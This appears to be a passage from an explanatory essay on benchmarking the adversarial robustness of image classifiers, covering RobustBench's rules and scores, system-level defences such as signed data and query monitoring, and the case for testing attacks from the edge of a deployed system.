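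The ranking may understate what is now possible, since its newest entry dates from 2024. The CIFAR-10 model by Wu and colleagues has slightly lower robust accuracy than the leader but correctly classifies 95.76% of ordinary pictures. On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports beating the earlier record by 11.4 points after training on a huge collection of pictures from the web. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports 71.54%, which would be more than nine points above the ranking's leader if both used the same budget.

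In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues investigate whether some of the artificial pictures resemble the test pictures closely enough to inflate the scores.

Robust models still make many more mistakes on unaltered inputs. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison is 99.5% accurate, so the leading robust model makes about 13 times as many errors. On ImageNet, the leading robust model makes more than twice as many. Some of that difference comes from the models' design and training data. Bunzel found average accuracy gaps of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet between robust and ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

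By the earlier break-even calculation, if attackers altered one input in 10,000, losing 5.9 points of accuracy on ordinary inputs would be worthwhile only if an error on an attacked input did about 780 times as much harm as an error on an ordinary one. This assumes the robust model gets 75% of attacked inputs right and the ordinary model gets none.

### What the ranking leaves out

Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of model because standard attacks tend to fail on them whether or not they are robust.

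If a model's gradients are zero, as when it rounds its inputs, the tester must choose a suitable smooth substitute for each defence. A model that uses random numbers may give different answers to the same picture, which changes what robust accuracy means. When a model solves an optimisation problem before answering, its gradients are very difficult to compute or require a lot of computation.

These rules respond to a real problem, since many of the defences that failed in the 2018 retest had zero gradients or used random numbers. But the second rule also covers randomised smoothing, which has a proof of robustness. RobustBench's documentation criticises the defences these rules cover, but exempts those with "concrete provable guarantees" from this criticism. Croce and colleagues concede that the rules could bias the ranking and say they will relax them if reliable standard tests become available.

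A broader restriction is that each entry must be a function that takes a picture and returns a score for every class. This excludes a camera that signs its images. It also excludes a detector that stores earlier queries, because its response depends on more than the current picture.

Some newer tests have kept the same focus. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) introduces its subject with self-driving cars and video surveillance, but its benchmark covers only attacks that alter stored images without using patches. The limit was practical, because earlier papers had used different data and measures and the aim was to make attacks comparable. However, a detector's score on this benchmark doesn't measure how well it copes with a sticker in front of a camera.

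### Thirty-one defences inside the model

In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual threat model has narrowed research on defences. They looked at the 31 defences against evasion in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the public library that GARD's researchers had extended. All 31 either filter the model's inputs or try to make the model more accurate on attacked inputs, and none protects another part of the system.

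The count doesn't prove that the threat model caused the gap. The toolbox is for testing models, so it would naturally contain defences for models. Security engineers also developed passwords, signatures and rate limits long before anyone attacked neural networks, so they may see no reason to publish them again as defences for machine learning.

The stronger part of the argument concerns how researchers score a defence. AutoAttack gives the attacker the model's input directly, which bypasses most protection outside the model:

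| Protection | What it does in a real system | Why the score stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Keeps most people away from the data | The tester already has access |
| Signed data stream | Exposes changes made after the camera records an image | The tester inserts the change after the signature check |
| Several sensors | Forces an attacker to make different inputs agree | The test model receives one picture |
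| Rate limit | Slows or stops repeated attempts | The tester runs a private copy |
| Human review | Catches some errors before anyone acts on them | The test ends with the model's answer |

Some invented figures show how much this can matter. Suppose an attacker with exact control fools an ordinary model every time and a robust one 25% of the time. Signing the data keeps nine attackers in ten from setting the pixels, and a reviewer catches half the wrong answers. If the protections work independently, an attack on the ordinary model succeeds

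1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%

of the time. Attacks on the robust model succeed 25% of the time without these protections and 1.25% of the time with them. AutoAttack would still score the ordinary model at 0% and the robust one at 75%. The advantage of the signature could disappear quickly, though, if someone who got past it once could do so again whenever they liked.

The system around the model matters in real attacks. The fraudsters who fooled the Chinese tax office's face check used a modified phone that bypassed the camera and fed their images straight to the model, according to Eykholt and colleagues. This gave them exact control of the input, but training the model against small pixel changes would do little to stop impersonation. A reliable check that the images came from a real camera would have blocked this route.

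The email security company Proofpoint included its model's scores in the headers of the messages it scanned. Researchers collected the scores and used them to train a substitute model. Removing the scores from the headers would have made this harder without changing Proofpoint's model.

Eykholt and colleagues also criticise a 2023 attack on a hospital system that looks for improper access to patient records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who knows the detector's weights and much of the hospital's access log. An average week in the data has 82,498 requests, of which they estimate a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe only 140. Technical staff might have the rest of the log, but they could probably bypass the detector. The estimate leaves out what the doctor could learn by watching colleagues, but that would hardly make up the difference.

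### What query monitoring achieved

Eykholt and colleagues tested one system-level defence themselves, a detector that compared each query with the previous 50. They attacked two small CIFAR-10 models, one ordinary and one adversarially trained, and had to fool the model before the detector raised an alarm. They ran 100 trials of each combination. The table gives the number in which the detector raised an alarm first.

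| Detector | Gradient attack, ordinary model | Gradient attack, robust model | Square Attack, ordinary model | Square Attack, robust model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures the largest pixel difference | 65 | 94 | 66 | 76 |
| Compares short codes for similar pictures | 51 | 87 | 83 | 92 |
| Blacklight | 59 | 93 | 76 | 87 |

Each detector did better with the robust model, probably because the attacker needed more attempts to fool that model. With no detector, the gradient attack took about 7 queries against the ordinary model and 21 against the robust one. Robust training can therefore make monitoring more useful, which testing either defence alone would not show.

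These figures warrant caution for two reasons. Without a detector, the attacker won all 100 trials against the robust model, yet that model kept 51.59% accuracy in a standard test with the same kind of gradient attack, so the trials must have given the attacker more freedom than the standard test did. Someone with the weights would also have no reason to send every step of a gradient attack to a monitored service, because they could finish the attack on their own computer and send only the last picture. Eykholt and colleagues accept that only a robust model can help against an attack prepared in advance.

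They also tried a simple way around Blacklight, sending unrelated pictures between rounds of the attack so that the detector would forget the earlier rounds. With 35 harmless rounds in each gap, the detector's wins against the gradient attack fell from 93 to 75. With longer gaps, the attacker almost always won. Feng and colleagues had already beaten Blacklight with a different method.

Adding a sensor doesn't guarantee protection either, as Armory's results for the land classifier showed. A second sensor helps only if the system detects when the two disagree and responds appropriately.

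### Starting the test at the edge of the system

One reply to Eykholt and colleagues is that testers can also attack a system-level defence with full knowledge of how it works, and the poor results for Blacklight support this. The attack only has to start where an outsider would. The attacker may know the weights, the detector's rules and the layout of the network, but begins with the access the threat model allows, such as an ordinary account or the ability to place a sticker. If the attacker wants to set exact pixel values, gaining the access needed to do so is part of the attack.

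This keeps Kerckhoffs's principle without assuming exact control. It also gives defences no credit for secrets that offer little protection. Eykholt and colleagues point out that their attacker has to guess how many queries the detector remembers. An informed attacker would know the number is 50. The company could change it regularly, much as it would change a key, but the attacker could leave longer gaps. A test from the edge would measure how many extra queries those gaps require.

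Researchers have already worked in roughly this way. Chen, Carlini and Wagner told their attacker how the account-closing detector worked but still made the attacker open accounts. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes how a team with full access examined deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users. Even attackers who knew every software component and the model's weights seldom succeeded at the first attempt. The team therefore recommended that a system stop responding after several suspicious inputs, as a login page does after several wrong passwords.

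The team also found weaknesses that AutoAttack would miss, many of them in the ordinary code that combined the answers of several models. In one example, the first model failed to reject an invalid input, so later models processed something they were not designed to handle. Improving each model separately would not have fixed the fault. On video, physical attacks often worked in some frames and failed in others, so the team suggested treating sudden changes in a system's answers as a warning.

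Tests from the edge are hard to repeat and compare. Anyone can download a ranked model and rerun AutoAttack, but few outsiders can obtain a company's entire system or permission to attack it. Two companies may also differ too much in their accounts, sensors and reviewers for their results to be comparable. Evtimov and colleagues propose judging a defence by the effort it forces on an attacker relative to the effort it requires of the defender. That effort could include money, time or accounts lost, and testers would have to decide how to weigh them. DARPA faces the same difficulty with SABER's score.

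The two tests are almost the same for a malware detector installed on customers' computers, as Cylance's was. An attacker can run trials on a private copy, where rate limits and account closures on the company's servers have no effect, so the detector itself has to provide most of the protection.
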